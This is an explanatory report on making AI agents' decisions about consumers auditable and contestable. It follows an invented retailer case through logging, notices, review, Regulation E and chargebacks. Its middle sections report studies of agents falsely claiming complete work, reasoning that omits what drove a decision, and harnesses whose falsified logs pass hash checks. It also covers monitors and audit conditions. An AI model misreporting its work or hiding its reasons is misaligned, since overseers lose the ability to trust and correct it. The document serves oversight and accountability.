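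Whether a right applies also depends on who was harmed and who used the AI. The GDPR protects only individuals, so the car rental firms that lost service when an agent deleted PocketOS's database have no claim under it. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. That exclusion is reasonable for someone whose agent sorts family photographs, but less so for a hobbyist whose agent publishes attacks on strangers. The operator of MJ Rathbun might well have qualified for it.

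Privacy is another reason to limit who can ask. If the retailer explained the flag to Julia, it would disclose Tom's return and its suspicion of fraud, and being married to him doesn't entitle her to his data. But she has her own GDPR rights against the payment company, which processed and declined her purchase. That company could notify her without revealing what Tom had bought.

Critics mostly want to make the existing rights easier to use. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that an explanation must give people enough information to recognise a breach and complain to a regulator. It bases this partly on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but that case interpreted the GDPR, and a court might not apply all of its reasoning to Article 86. BEUC also wants companies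 that refuse an explanation to give reasons by a fixed deadline, and deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked.

Explanations given without a request would help people in Julia's position, but BEUC's proposal covers only high-risk systems. As long as fraud detection is not listed as high-risk, the payment company could still decline her card without explaining why.

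## Recording an agent's action and giving reasons for it

Whatever the law requires, the retailer can explain why it closed Tom's account only if it kept the right records at the time, including evidence of what happened, such as the warehouse scan and the command that closed the account. The retailer uses this evidence to tell Tom which rule it applied and which facts it relied on. The agent may also give its own explanation for acting, while it works or when someone asks later.

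The retailer could paste that account into an email to Tom. This would take little effort and the account would read well, but it could be untrue even if it named a clause and cited the parcel's weight.

### Why the agent's own account can't replace the evidence

Agents often misreport what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security faults. They compared each agent's final report with a transcript showing which files it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file it was supposed to review. In 80.4% of those runs, the report falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every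 file.

An accurate report still leaves out most of what happened. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents' reports on 5,115 sessions mentioned an average of 9.4% of the logged actions. The median session had 59 actions, so some omissions are inevitable, but the action that harmed somebody may be among them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hasan and Biswas, who recommend tying agents' status reports to records of the agents' commands and to checks of what actually changed.

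All of this research concerns coding and similar work, where a transcript can settle what the agent did, but why it acted is harder to establish. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested this by giving 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, words about the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Young also describes a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which found that for some kinds of hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence as little as 25% of the time.

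The exact rates are uncertain because Young searched for keywords, which can miss paraphrases, and because a mention of the professor isn't necessarily an admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer. In a companion study, Young found that the choice of classifier can shift such rates by up to 30 percentage points.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, which are closer to Tom's. They changed one detail in an application, checked whether the model's decision changed, and then looked for that detail in its reasoning. When they added a sentence about belonging to a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate rose by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. In one pair of otherwise identical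 applications, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either applicant would have received a specific and plausible explanation that left out the detail that changed the decision.

Newer models may be harder to check this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. Stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some training gives them more control over what they write. The retailer also may not have the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

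The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping when it is available. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It is most useful for finding things to investigate. If the agent wrote that Tom's postcode looked suspicious, a reviewer should look into that, but the postcode may have played a part even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

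A better way for the retailer to test a stated reason is to run the case again with one fact changed, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did. If the agent still closes the account when the parcel weighs four kilos, the weight wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one. An agent's decisions can vary between runs, so the retailer should repeat the test several times. It also needs the original inputs and the same version of the model, so it has to save or identify both at the time of the decision.

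### Five conditions for a usable record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) names five conditions that must hold for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. It argues that if any one of them fails, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

| Condition | What the auditor can establish | How a record of Tom's case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | The log says "account updated" |
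| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, blocked attempts and approvals | The log omits a blocked first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed a stated rule | The log has no field for human approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what set the action in motion, along the whole chain | The log names the account system but not the agent |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the record | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

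Policy checkability matters most when someone designs the log. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the log, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events are recorded. If the retailer requires a person to approve every closure, its log needs an approval field from the start. The proof covers rules that software can check. A rule such as "close accounts only when it is fair" would still need human judgement.

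The integrity of a record of an agent's actions can be graded on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, people can add entries but can't delete or reorder them. At level 2, each entry contains a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the one before it, so a later change breaks the chain. At level 3, the entries also carry digital signatures, which an outsider can verify.

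Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects as evidence that the problem is real. The scan found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security faults, so they are only indirect evidence of bad records.

A test of a checkpoint called Aegis is more relevant to the retailer. Aegis stops each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed and chained record. In the test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is not a good reason to avoid keeping records. False alarms could be a bigger problem, because at the same rate an agent that makes a million harmless calls a day would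 trigger 12,000 of them.

Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover without logs. They hid a statistical signal in the text that several cooperating agents produced, then used it to identify which agent had written each part. They attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in the main tests. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, the method identified the right agent only 21–24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The signal might help identify who wrote a text after a log has disappeared, but it can't show what an agent did to Tom's account.

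The same research group built all three tools and hasn't yet done a complete audit of one working system. The five conditions are therefore a well-argued checklist, with evidence that parts of it are practical.

### Ten questions about one decision

A log can meet all five conditions and still be nearly useless to the person who has to answer Tom's complaint, because the decision may be hard to find among several hundred steps. Brandes looks at the record of a single decision. A reader should be able to use that record to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and grades the form behind the DSA's public database against them. The last column shows how the retailer could answer each question.

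| Question | Does the DSA form answer it? | Answer for Tom's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | Partly | The agent claimed that Tom returned an empty box |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | No | A light parcel can also mean a scanning mistake |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | The recorded weight |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | The returns agent, with no human approval |
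| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | Clause 4.2, because 300 grams is far below four kilos |
| What was the result, where and for how long? | Yes | Account closed until staff reopen it |
| What does the decision not establish? | Partly | That Tom committed fraud |
| What must stay true for it to stand? | No | The recorded weight |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | No | Yes, from saved inputs, though the agent's answer may vary |
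| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | With the complaints team, over the weight or the rule |

The user's own notice should explain how to challenge the decision. The eighth question would help Tom most, because if the record lists the weight as a condition of the closure, the retailer's software can reopen the case automatically when someone corrects the weight.

A form with the right fields doesn't guarantee useful answers. Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, nearly all from 2 November 2026. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for that explanation. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another stated that it had entered the decision date as the content date so that it could upload the statement. The sample is small, and a language model graded it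 before Brandes checked the grades, but the examples are easy to verify.

Brandes's own record format has the same weakness. Its software accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks rejected that record but accepted one that falsely described a split decision as unanimous. Software can check whether a record is complete and consistent, but a person has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. Checking whether they are true requires evidence from outside the record.

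A true record can also describe a wrong decision. The retailer might truthfully record that its agent closed the account because the system listed the parcel at 300 grams. That record still helps Tom because it shows him which fact to dispute.

### Why someone else has to keep a record too

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why companies can't settle doubts about their logs just by saying, as they often do, that the logs are tamper-proof. It starts with a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, the firm has to state the exact rule, the emails and period it covers, which records would settle the claim, who writes those records, and how an auditor will decide. In this invented case, the auditor has logs from the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the gateway that every outgoing email passes through.

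The auditor finds one email for which the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window. The approval server's log is complete and has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so this one email disproves the claim. The confirmation click shows only that something happened in the agent's own interface under the user's account.

For another email, nobody can find an approval, but the server's log for that hour has been lost. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure and shouldn't treat the silence as proof of a violation. (Tom's complaint is a different matter. The retailer was responsible for keeping the log, so it shouldn't be able to reject his complaint because the log is missing. The dispute bodies' default decisions already follow this principle.)

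Finally, the agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails while the gateway lists four. A signature helps detect changes to existing entries, but it can't reveal that an action was never recorded. Zhao proves that an auditor who sees only the agent's records cannot confirm that every action followed the rule, because an unrecorded violation would leave those records unchanged.

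An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. They then made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The log's hash chain passed verification every time.

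Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 logs, the most reliable AI reader spotted 49% of the altered copies, and panels of human readers spotted 37%. Comparing the log with a second one, kept outside the harness, worked much better. The second log recorded every message to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

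The comparison also revealed an accidental bug in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. In 19 of 28 runs, its logs looked complete but omitted tool calls that the model had made. Such a bug can mislead a reviewer as badly as deliberate falsification.

The second log's reliability depends on the company that runs it. For the strictest test, Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the second log exactly. The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a customer-service agent that works across several companies' systems may be harder to monitor.

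Even a perfect second log of the agent's work wouldn't help Tom much, because it would only confirm that the agent read "300 grams". The mistake happened earlier, in the warehouse. Dai and colleagues built a similar case in which a program changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result then appeared in the log of the model's messages, and only the separate record of the test process exposed it. For Tom, the separate record is the weight the postal carrier measured when he handed in the parcel. The retailer needs a second source for the facts that justify a serious action, as well as for what the agent did.

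### A complete record of the closed account

The following record covers only the closure. The refusal and the fraud flag would each have a separate record. All the values are invented. The "gateway" is software between the agent and the retailer's other systems, and a team that doesn't run the agent controls it. The last column marks each field that addresses a fault in the platform records.

| Field | Sample value | Who writes it | Platform fault it answers |
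|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4471-B, linked to 4471-A (refund) and 4471-C (fraud flag) | Case system | Replies without case numbers |
| Action and effect | Account 88213 closed; customer can't log in or order | Account system | – |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 14:07 | Account system | Impossible or copied dates |
| Agent | Returns agent 5.2, acting for the retailer; model version and inputs saved | Gateway | – |
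| Fact relied on | Parcel 7730 weighed 300 g; the machine weighs about 4 kg | Warehouse scale | Facts that would fit any decision |
| Stored evidence | Photograph of the parcel on the scale | Warehouse camera | Content that platforms couldn't find at appeal |
| Second source | Carrier's weight: not requested | Gateway; carrier, if asked | Two records copied from one faulty source |
| Rule | Returns Policy, version 7, clause 4.2: "We may close an account after an empty-box return" | Policy archive | Vague references such as "Sections 3.2" |
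| Automation | Software detected; software decided | Gateway | Unclear or false automation labels |
| Human approval | None | Approval system | "Partially automated" with no person involved |
| Earlier attempts | 14:05, blocked because the agent gave no clause | Gateway | – |
| Depends on | The recorded weight | Case system | – |
| Limits | May be a scanning mistake; not a finding of fraud | Case system | – |
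| How to undo it | Staff can reopen the account until 12 April 2027 | Account system | – |
| Agent's own account | "Pattern consistent with return fraud" (unverified) | Agent | – |
| Notice | Full text, delivered at 14:09 | Mail server | Restrictions without notice |
| Challenge and result | None yet | Complaints system | No field for complaints or reversals |
| Seal | Signed; fingerprint stored with an outside company | Gateway; outside company | – |

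The agent writes only one of these 18 fields, and that one is labeled as unverified in the record. The retailer can fill in most of the others automatically from systems it already has.

The automation label is set from the approval system's entries, so nobody chooses it. If the system has no entry for the closure of Tom's account, the closure is labeled as decided by software. An approval should count only if it names his account or a list that includes it, so that a general permission to "close suspicious accounts" isn't counted as human review of each case. As Zhao points out, even a proper approval doesn't show what the person who gave it understood.

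The field for the second source is the most useful one here. A reviewer can see from it that the retailer closed an account based on a single measurement and never asked for the carrier's. The photograph might let the reviewer decide even sooner, because it would probably show a box far too small for a coffee machine.

### The notice Tom receives

The record is too long and too technical to send to a customer. Tom needs to know what happened, which fact and rule the retailer relied on, and what he can do about it:

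> **We have closed your account (reference 4471-B)**
>
> Dear Tom,
>
> We closed your account at 14:07 on 12 October 2026. You can no longer log in or place orders.
>
> You returned a coffee machine, and our warehouse recorded your parcel at 300 grams. The machine weighs about four kilos. Clause 4.2 of our Returns Policy says, "We may close an account after an empty-box return."
>
> Software made this decision, and no person has checked it. The low weight may be a scanning mistake. We have not found that you committed fraud.
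>
> If the weight is wrong, you can reply to this email by 12 April 2027 without logging in. A postal receipt that shows the parcel's weight would help. You can also ask us for the photograph of the parcel. A member of staff who can reopen your account will read your reply.
>
> We also refused your refund (4471-A) and sent a fraud report to your payment company (4471-C) because of the recorded weight. If you tell us the weight is wrong, we will reconsider all three decisions.

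A language model could write the connecting sentences, but the retailer's software should copy the weight, the clause and the statement about automation directly from the record. It should also store the exact text it sent, so that a reviewer doesn't have to guess what Tom knew.

A retailer's lawyers may dislike the sentence about software, which gives Tom an argument under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the sentence about a scanning mistake, which invites him to object. But both sentences are true, and the retailer already knows the facts in them. If the notice makes the decision look reckless, the retailer should change how it closes accounts.

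### What the record costs and what it can keep private

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping these records. In the strictest test by Dai and colleagues, the second log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form they actually stored it. If the record of each of the retailer's disputed returns took up five megabytes, including photographs, 100,000 records would fit on an ordinary laptop.

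Keeping honest records takes more resources. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Requiring more fields leaves more to falsify, which is another reason to have different systems write them.

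Privacy is a more serious concern, because a detailed log of everything an agent reads would contain a lot about people who never complain. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and recording only what a rule requires, but admit they haven't shown which of these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields the decision rule needs and restrict who can see it and for how long. The outside company needs only a fingerprint of Tom's photograph. This is enough to prove later that nobody has changed the picture, and the company never receives a copy of his name and address.

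The retailer also has to protect its fraud checks. Someone who reads Tom's notice learns that the warehouse weighs parcels, and could put a brick in the next box. This is a real cost, but most people could guess that a warehouse weighs its parcels, and opening the box would expose the brick. The retailer can keep the less obvious details out of the notice and still show them to a reviewer who is bound to confidentiality:

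| Material | In Tom's notice? | Open to a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded weight and exact clause | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of the parcel | On request | Yes |
| Company that received the fraud flag | Yes | Yes |
| Weight difference that triggers a refusal | No | Yes |
| Fraud score and how the retailer calculates it | No, only the facts that led to the decision | Yes |
| Instructions to the agent | No | Yes |
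| Agent's written reasoning | No | Yes, marked as unverified |
| Warehouse worker's identity | No | Staff number, if it matters |
| Other customers' returns | No | Yes, without names |

The same division protects trade secrets, in line with the CJEU's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But the retailer can't withhold what Tom needs to contest the decision. Suppose it had closed his account because his phone was once linked to a known fraudster. It could withhold the fraudster's name and the way it traced the phone, but it would have to tell Tom that the phone was the reason. Otherwise he couldn't reply that he had bought it second-hand.

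Logs split among several companies may be the hardest problem to control. The retailer has the warehouse scan and the account history, while the agent's vendor may hold the tool calls, the model provider the messages, and the payment company the record of what it did with the flag. Aegis, the checkpoint that Nian and colleagues tested, records which component made a call but not the whole chain of companies and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues also say it is an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict when none of them holds the complete record.

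A shared reference number would solve part of this. If every company stores "4471" with its own entries, the retailer can ask each one for the matching material without searching through everything about Tom. Splitting the records also has an advantage, because the retailer can't rewrite the provider's copy or the weight the carrier recorded. But the retailer has to secure access to those records in its contracts before the agent starts work, because the vendor may already have deleted the log by the time Tom complains.

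## Reviewing a challenge and repairing the harm

Tom replies to the retailer's email with a postal receipt showing that his parcel weighed four kilos. By then, the agent has already refused his refund, closed his account and sent the fraud flag. The retailer could have had someone approve each action in advance, or it could have told Tom what was planned and waited a day or two in case he objected.

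### Before the action, during a delay, or afterwards

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 100,000 actions a month that affect people, and 2% of them are wrong. One in ten of the people it wrongs challenges the action, and another 300 people mistakenly challenge correct actions. A reviewer takes three minutes to approve an action and catches 80% of the errors. Investigating a challenge takes 15 minutes, and the reviewer upholds 90% of the justified ones.

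| Timing | Cases reviewed | Reviewer hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Delay, with review if someone objects | 500 | 125 | 180 | 1,820 |
| Review afterwards, if someone objects | 500 | 125 | 180 | 1,820 |

The last two rows have the same totals, but with a delay the 180 wrong actions never take effect. However, the 98,000 correct actions have to wait too. A delay also helps only people who hear about the action in time, and fewer of them may object if they have only a day. Delays suit actions that are hard to undo and can wait without much loss. The fraud flag is usually such an action, unless the fraud is still going on.

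Approval in advance corrects nearly nine times as many errors as review afterwards, but takes 40 times as many hours. It would require 33 full-time reviewers, each working 150 hours a month. Review afterwards would correct as many errors only if 89% of the people wronged complained.

However, the 80% depends on reviewers staying alert through 100,000 approvals. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval leads to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. If the reviewers caught only 9% of the errors, they would correct no more than the challenges do. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore require approval only for serious or hard-to-reverse actions, uncertain cases, and actions that affect someone other than the agent's user. Approving only the 5,000 most serious actions would take 250 hours.

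The main weakness of relying on complaints is that 1,820 errors remain. The retailer can reduce that number by looking for the cause of each mistake it finds. If one faulty scale produced 1,000 of the 2,000 errors, a single upheld challenge could lead the retailer to all 1,000.

### Receiving the challenge

US banks already follow a detailed procedure, set by Regulation E, for disputed debit card payments, bank transfers and some other payments. The regulation implements a 1978 law on electronic transfers. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, publishes the text with official comments in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*.

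The retailer should handle Tom's challenge because it is the agent's principal. The agent's vendor may understand the agent better, but it can't pay the refund or reopen the account. The payment company controls what happens to the flag, and Julia is more likely to contact that company than to contact the retailer. Each company should therefore accept a challenge and forward it.

Regulation E takes a similar approach within one bank. The bank may require customers to use a particular phone number or address only if it has reasonable procedures for redirecting those who try another. A phone call is enough to start the process, and the customer doesn't need to give an account number if the bank can identify the account. By the same logic, if Tom tells the retailer's chatbot, "You weighed the wrong parcel," the retailer should treat that as a challenge.

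A customer can also trigger the procedure by asking for information to find out whether there was an error. Julia needs a rule like this, because all she knows is that her card stopped working.

### What to suspend during the review

The retailer could leave everything in place until it decides, which protects it if Tom is lying, or reverse everything at once, which protects him if he is telling the truth. Regulation E combines the two approaches. A bank normally has ten business days to decide. If it needs longer, it must first credit the customer with the disputed amount, including any interest, and let them use it.

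| Step | Time limit under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| Customer reports the error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it |
| Bank decides without a provisional credit | 10 business days (20 for new accounts) |
| Bank decides with a provisional credit | 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases and some other payments |
| Bank corrects the error | One business day after finding it |
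| Bank reports the result | Three business days after finishing |

The bank can take the credit back if it finds no error, and it may withhold up to $50 in some cases of suspected unauthorised payment. A retailer has no account to recover the money from, so a dishonest customer could keep it. The retailer could reasonably wait ten days if the customer offers no evidence, and pay at once if they send a receipt like Tom's.

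Tom's three problems need different treatment:

| Action | During the review | If Tom is right | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund refused | Pay €180 provisionally | Make the payment final and add interest | Bank's payment reference |
| Account closed | Reopen it, but hold new refunds for a manual check | Remove the limit and the note on his file | Tom can log in and order |
| Fraud flag sent | Tell the payment company that Tom disputes it | Withdraw it everywhere it went | Written confirmation from each recipient |

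Suspending an action can also be dangerous. If an agent locked an account because a thief appeared to be emptying it, unlocking it during the review could let the thief take what is left. The owner should prove their identity first, and the company should complete that check within hours.

Ten business days is too long to wait for an answer about some agent actions. The woman whom the landlord's agent removed from the list needs an answer while the flat is still free. If the landlord can't check within a day, he can put her back on the list while he looks into it, with little inconvenience to himself.

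### Who should review

The retailer could ask the same agent to look again, use a different model, give the case to an employee, or send it to an outside body. Asking the same agent is quick and will catch some random errors, but the agent would probably reject Tom's challenge if it still relied on the 300 grams. A different model may have the same problem because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, it can still depend on the same incomplete record.

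An employee can call the warehouse, but may also defer to the software. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showing that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Interrupting people helps only if it makes them think about the case. This research concerns AI advice in general, so it doesn't show how often complaint reviewers defer. The retailer can measure how often they do by mixing old cases that it knows the agent got wrong among the new ones. It can also have reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, though this takes longer.

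Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested how well a language model can judge appeals. The appeals came from sellers whom an online marketplace had restricted. A first reviewer had rejected each one, and a more expert second reviewer then examined it again. The test measured how often the model reached the same decision as the second reviewer:

| System | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% |
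| Model that could also ask for more information | 87.5% |
| The same, with structured records of past appeals | 95.8% |

The test set behind these percentages contained only 27 appeals. The second reviewer had sided with the seller in 19 of them, so a program that granted every appeal would have agreed with the reviewer 70.4% of the time. The published figures of 87.5% and 95.8% are also impossible with 27 cases, but they match 21 and 23 out of 24. If there were 24 cases, the final improvement came from two appeals, and the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 79% to nearly 100%.

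The marketplace then ran the system on 136 live appeals. It agreed with the human reviewer in 132 of them, or 97.1% (the paper's abstract gives 96.3%), and it never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked. Du and colleagues attribute the disagreements to internal tools that the reviewer used and the system lacked. But their figures for each outcome imply that the system would have rejected one seller whom the reviewer reinstated, which is the more serious kind of mistake for someone appealing.

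A human reviewer's agreement with the system doesn't prove that the decision was correct. If reviewers saw the system's answer before deciding, some of their agreement could be deference.

The results support letting software grant a challenge on its own only when the evidence is clear, and a person must approve every refusal. In the live test, all 47 of the system's approvals matched the reviewer's decision, though a sample of that size can't rule out a mistake rate of about 6%. Regulation E also allows a bank to give customers what they ask for without investigating. The retailer could start with small refunds, where a wrong approval costs little.

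An outside body is the most independent reviewer, but it is slower and depends on the retailer for evidence. It makes most sense as a second stage for serious cases, such as a fraud flag that the retailer refuses to withdraw.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The most useful finding in the marketplace study is that second reviewers often reached a different decision because they had checked something new, such as a supplier database or whether an invoice was genuine. Successful appeals in the test set involved an average of 4.9 checks, compared with 2.0 for the others. A reviewer who only rereads the agent's record will therefore miss many of the agent's mistakes.

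Tom's reviewer should look at his receipt, the photograph of the parcel and the weight recorded by the carrier before reading the agent's explanation, because the explanation may persuade them if they read it first. The reviewer also needs the authority to get more evidence and to overrule the agent.

Regulation E contains a similar rule. When a dispute involves an outside company that has no agreement with the bank, the bank may usually limit its investigation to its own records, but it must look beyond the payment instruction if other information in those records could help. It must investigate promptly, without waiting for the customer to send a signed statement. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and, if the customer asks, provide understandable copies of the documents it relied on.

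Thorough checking can take a long time. Du and colleagues describe a seller whom the marketplace penalised after a customer received expired food. The seller won after three stages and 107 days, helped by a warehouse inspection and direct contact with the supplier. Each check was reasonable, but a small business might not survive 107 days without sales. That risk is the strongest argument for granting provisional relief during long investigations.

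### Repairing the harm from the fraud flag

The retailer can pay Tom in a minute. The flag is harder, because deleting it from the retailer's system does nothing to the payment company's copy. Repair has to follow the flag to everyone who used it:

1. The retailer tells the payment company that the flag was wrong, quoting reference 4471-C.
2. The payment company removes it, recalculates any risk score based on it, and unblocks the card.
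3. It sends the correction to every company that received the flag or the score.
4. Those companies do the same and confirm what they changed.
5. The retailer compensates Tom and Julia for losses that the corrections can't reverse.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If the payment company combined the flag with other signals in a single score, deleting the flag may leave the score unchanged.

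The third step works only if each company recorded where it sent the information. The retailer could require this in its contract with the payment company. It could also make every automated flag expire after, say, 30 days unless a person has confirmed it. Some real fraudsters would benefit if nobody confirmed their flags in time. But expiry protects people like Julia, who never learn that a flag exists, and people whose corrections get lost between companies.

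Compensation should cover losses that Tom and Julia can show. Suppose Julia's card failed while she was buying a train ticket and she later paid €40 more for the same journey. The retailer should pay her the €40 because its false report caused the block, even though another company declined the card. The retailer can then settle with the payment company if that company relied too heavily on a single flag. Hours on the phone and embarrassment at the till are harder to price. A modest fixed payment for them would avoid an argument over the amount, though it would be too little for someone who had lost a job or a home.

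The retailer shouldn't close the case until it has the proof listed in the table above. An entry in its own system reading "flag withdrawn" shows only that the retailer sent a message. Banks sometimes fail to provide relief even when the law sets out exactly what they owe. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, reports that examiners have found banks that went more than ten business days without providing the required credit, or that left out the interest.

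### Who loses when the evidence is missing

If Tom had lost his receipt and the retailer had deleted the photograph, nobody could prove what was in the box, but someone would still have to bear the loss.

Under US payment law, the bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). If it can't, it must correct the error, subject to limits on what the customer must bear. Card disputes often work in a similar way. In a chargeback, the customer's bank reverses a card payment, and the merchant ultimately loses the money unless it can produce enough evidence that the customer authorised the purchase, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

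These defaults are binding, unlike default decisions under the DSA, so the customer gets the money. The company therefore has a much better reason to keep its records, and the customer doesn't have to prove what happened inside a system they can't see.

But a binding default will sometimes reward the wrong person. A customer who did send back an empty box could get €180 because a camera failed. Companies may also respond by refusing business. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants with no reliable way to prove authorisation to block purchases by AI agents. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank already blocks agents from shopping with card details customers have given them.

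The loss can also fall on a company that never had the evidence. When an agent buys something, the merchant may see only the agent platform's device and network data, not the browsing history it would normally use to defend itself. A fairer rule would place the burden on whoever could have kept the record. In Tom's case that is the retailer, which chose the agent and could have required its vendor to save the logs. If the vendor lost them, the retailer should pay Tom first and then recover the money from the vendor.

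How far the default should go depends on the remedy. A refund is a good candidate, because the retailer can lose at most €180 and perhaps some interest. The retailer should also withdraw a fraud flag it can't support, and it can send a new one if evidence turns up. But missing logs shouldn't entitle anyone to take over a bank account without proving it is theirs.

### When a person's own agent buys the wrong thing

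Payment rules are much less helpful when the customer appointed the agent. FBT Gibbons, another US law firm, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. Regulation E may not treat the payment as unauthorised, because the customer gave the agent access to the account. The regulation has no category for a customer who consented to a purchase but not to the one the agent made.

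Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, covers a different kind of mistake, one made by the person dealing with an automated agent. Suppose Tom means to order one coffee machine from a shop's agent and types 11. If the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, he can cancel the order, provided he promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the machines, and has not used or benefited from them. The shop can avoid this by showing him a confirmation screen, so the law gives companies a reason to let people check an action before the agent takes it.

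The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads this section more broadly, as letting people undo purchases their own agents make. That reading is doubtful because, in the version published as the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, the error must be one "made by the individual" while dealing with another person's electronic agent. If Tom's own agent ordered 11 machines, he would have to rely on other law, such as the law of mistake.

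Card networks have begun to write their own rules:

| Arrangement | If the customer's own agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|
| Visa, from October 2026 | The cardholder is responsible for the agent's actions, but ordinary disputes remain available |
| Mastercard | Public rules didn't mention agents as of spring 2026, so ordinary dispute rules apply |
| American Express, planned | The company covers eligible errors by registered agents |
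| Stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) | The customer usually has no right to a reversal |

The Visa entry comes from *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants. According to the guide, Visa treats a payment made by a registered agent provider as if the cardholder had made it. The rules also require the agent to stay within the cardholder's criteria, but they contain no special dispute procedure and don't specify how banks should treat an agent that goes beyond those criteria. A cardholder could still dispute the filter as not matching its description, but the dispute would fail if the shop described the filter correctly and the agent misread the page.

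American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the most generous plan. It would cover the full price and other reasonable charges if the purchase doesn't match an instruction the customer confirmed. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. Claims may fail if the instruction was too vague to check, such as a request for the "best" hotel. The protection isn't available yet, and American Express can change the terms.

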